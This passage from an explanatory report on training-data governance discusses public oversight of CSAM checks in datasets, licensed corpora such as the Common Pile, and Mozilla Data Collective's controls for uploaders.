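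Only governments can give these groups legal protection to search for CSAM, or force a curator to respond. A public body could approve organisations to run the checks, and could penalise hosts that ignore confirmed reports. It shouldn't normally choose the contents of research datasets, because a government could use that power to remove lawful material it dislikes.

### Smaller, licensed corpora

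Some developers could avoid much of this work by using smaller collections with known sources. The Common Pile, a licensed text collection from EleutherAI and its partners, is less than a fifth of the size FineWeb was when FineWeb was released. Its creators trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. This is good evidence that a licensed corpus can support a useful small model, but it doesn't show that one could replace web data for the largest models.

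The curators of a licensed collection can usually share the contents themselves, and they can contact the library or archive that supplied a faulty item. Mozilla Data Collective, which became an independent organisation in May 2026, gives suppliers more control. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), it now lets people who upload a dataset decide who can have it, and plans to let them charge for access. This helps people who choose to share their data, but not someone whose photograph is already in a web corpus.

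A licence deals mainly with copyright. A photographer can release a picture without asking the person in it, and someone can attach a free licence to a picture they had no right to share. The Common Pile includes some openly licensed web pages from Common Crawl. Licensed corpora therefore still need hash checks, a contact address and a way to recall copies, but their sources are fewer and better known, so a small team has a much better chance of managing these tasks.
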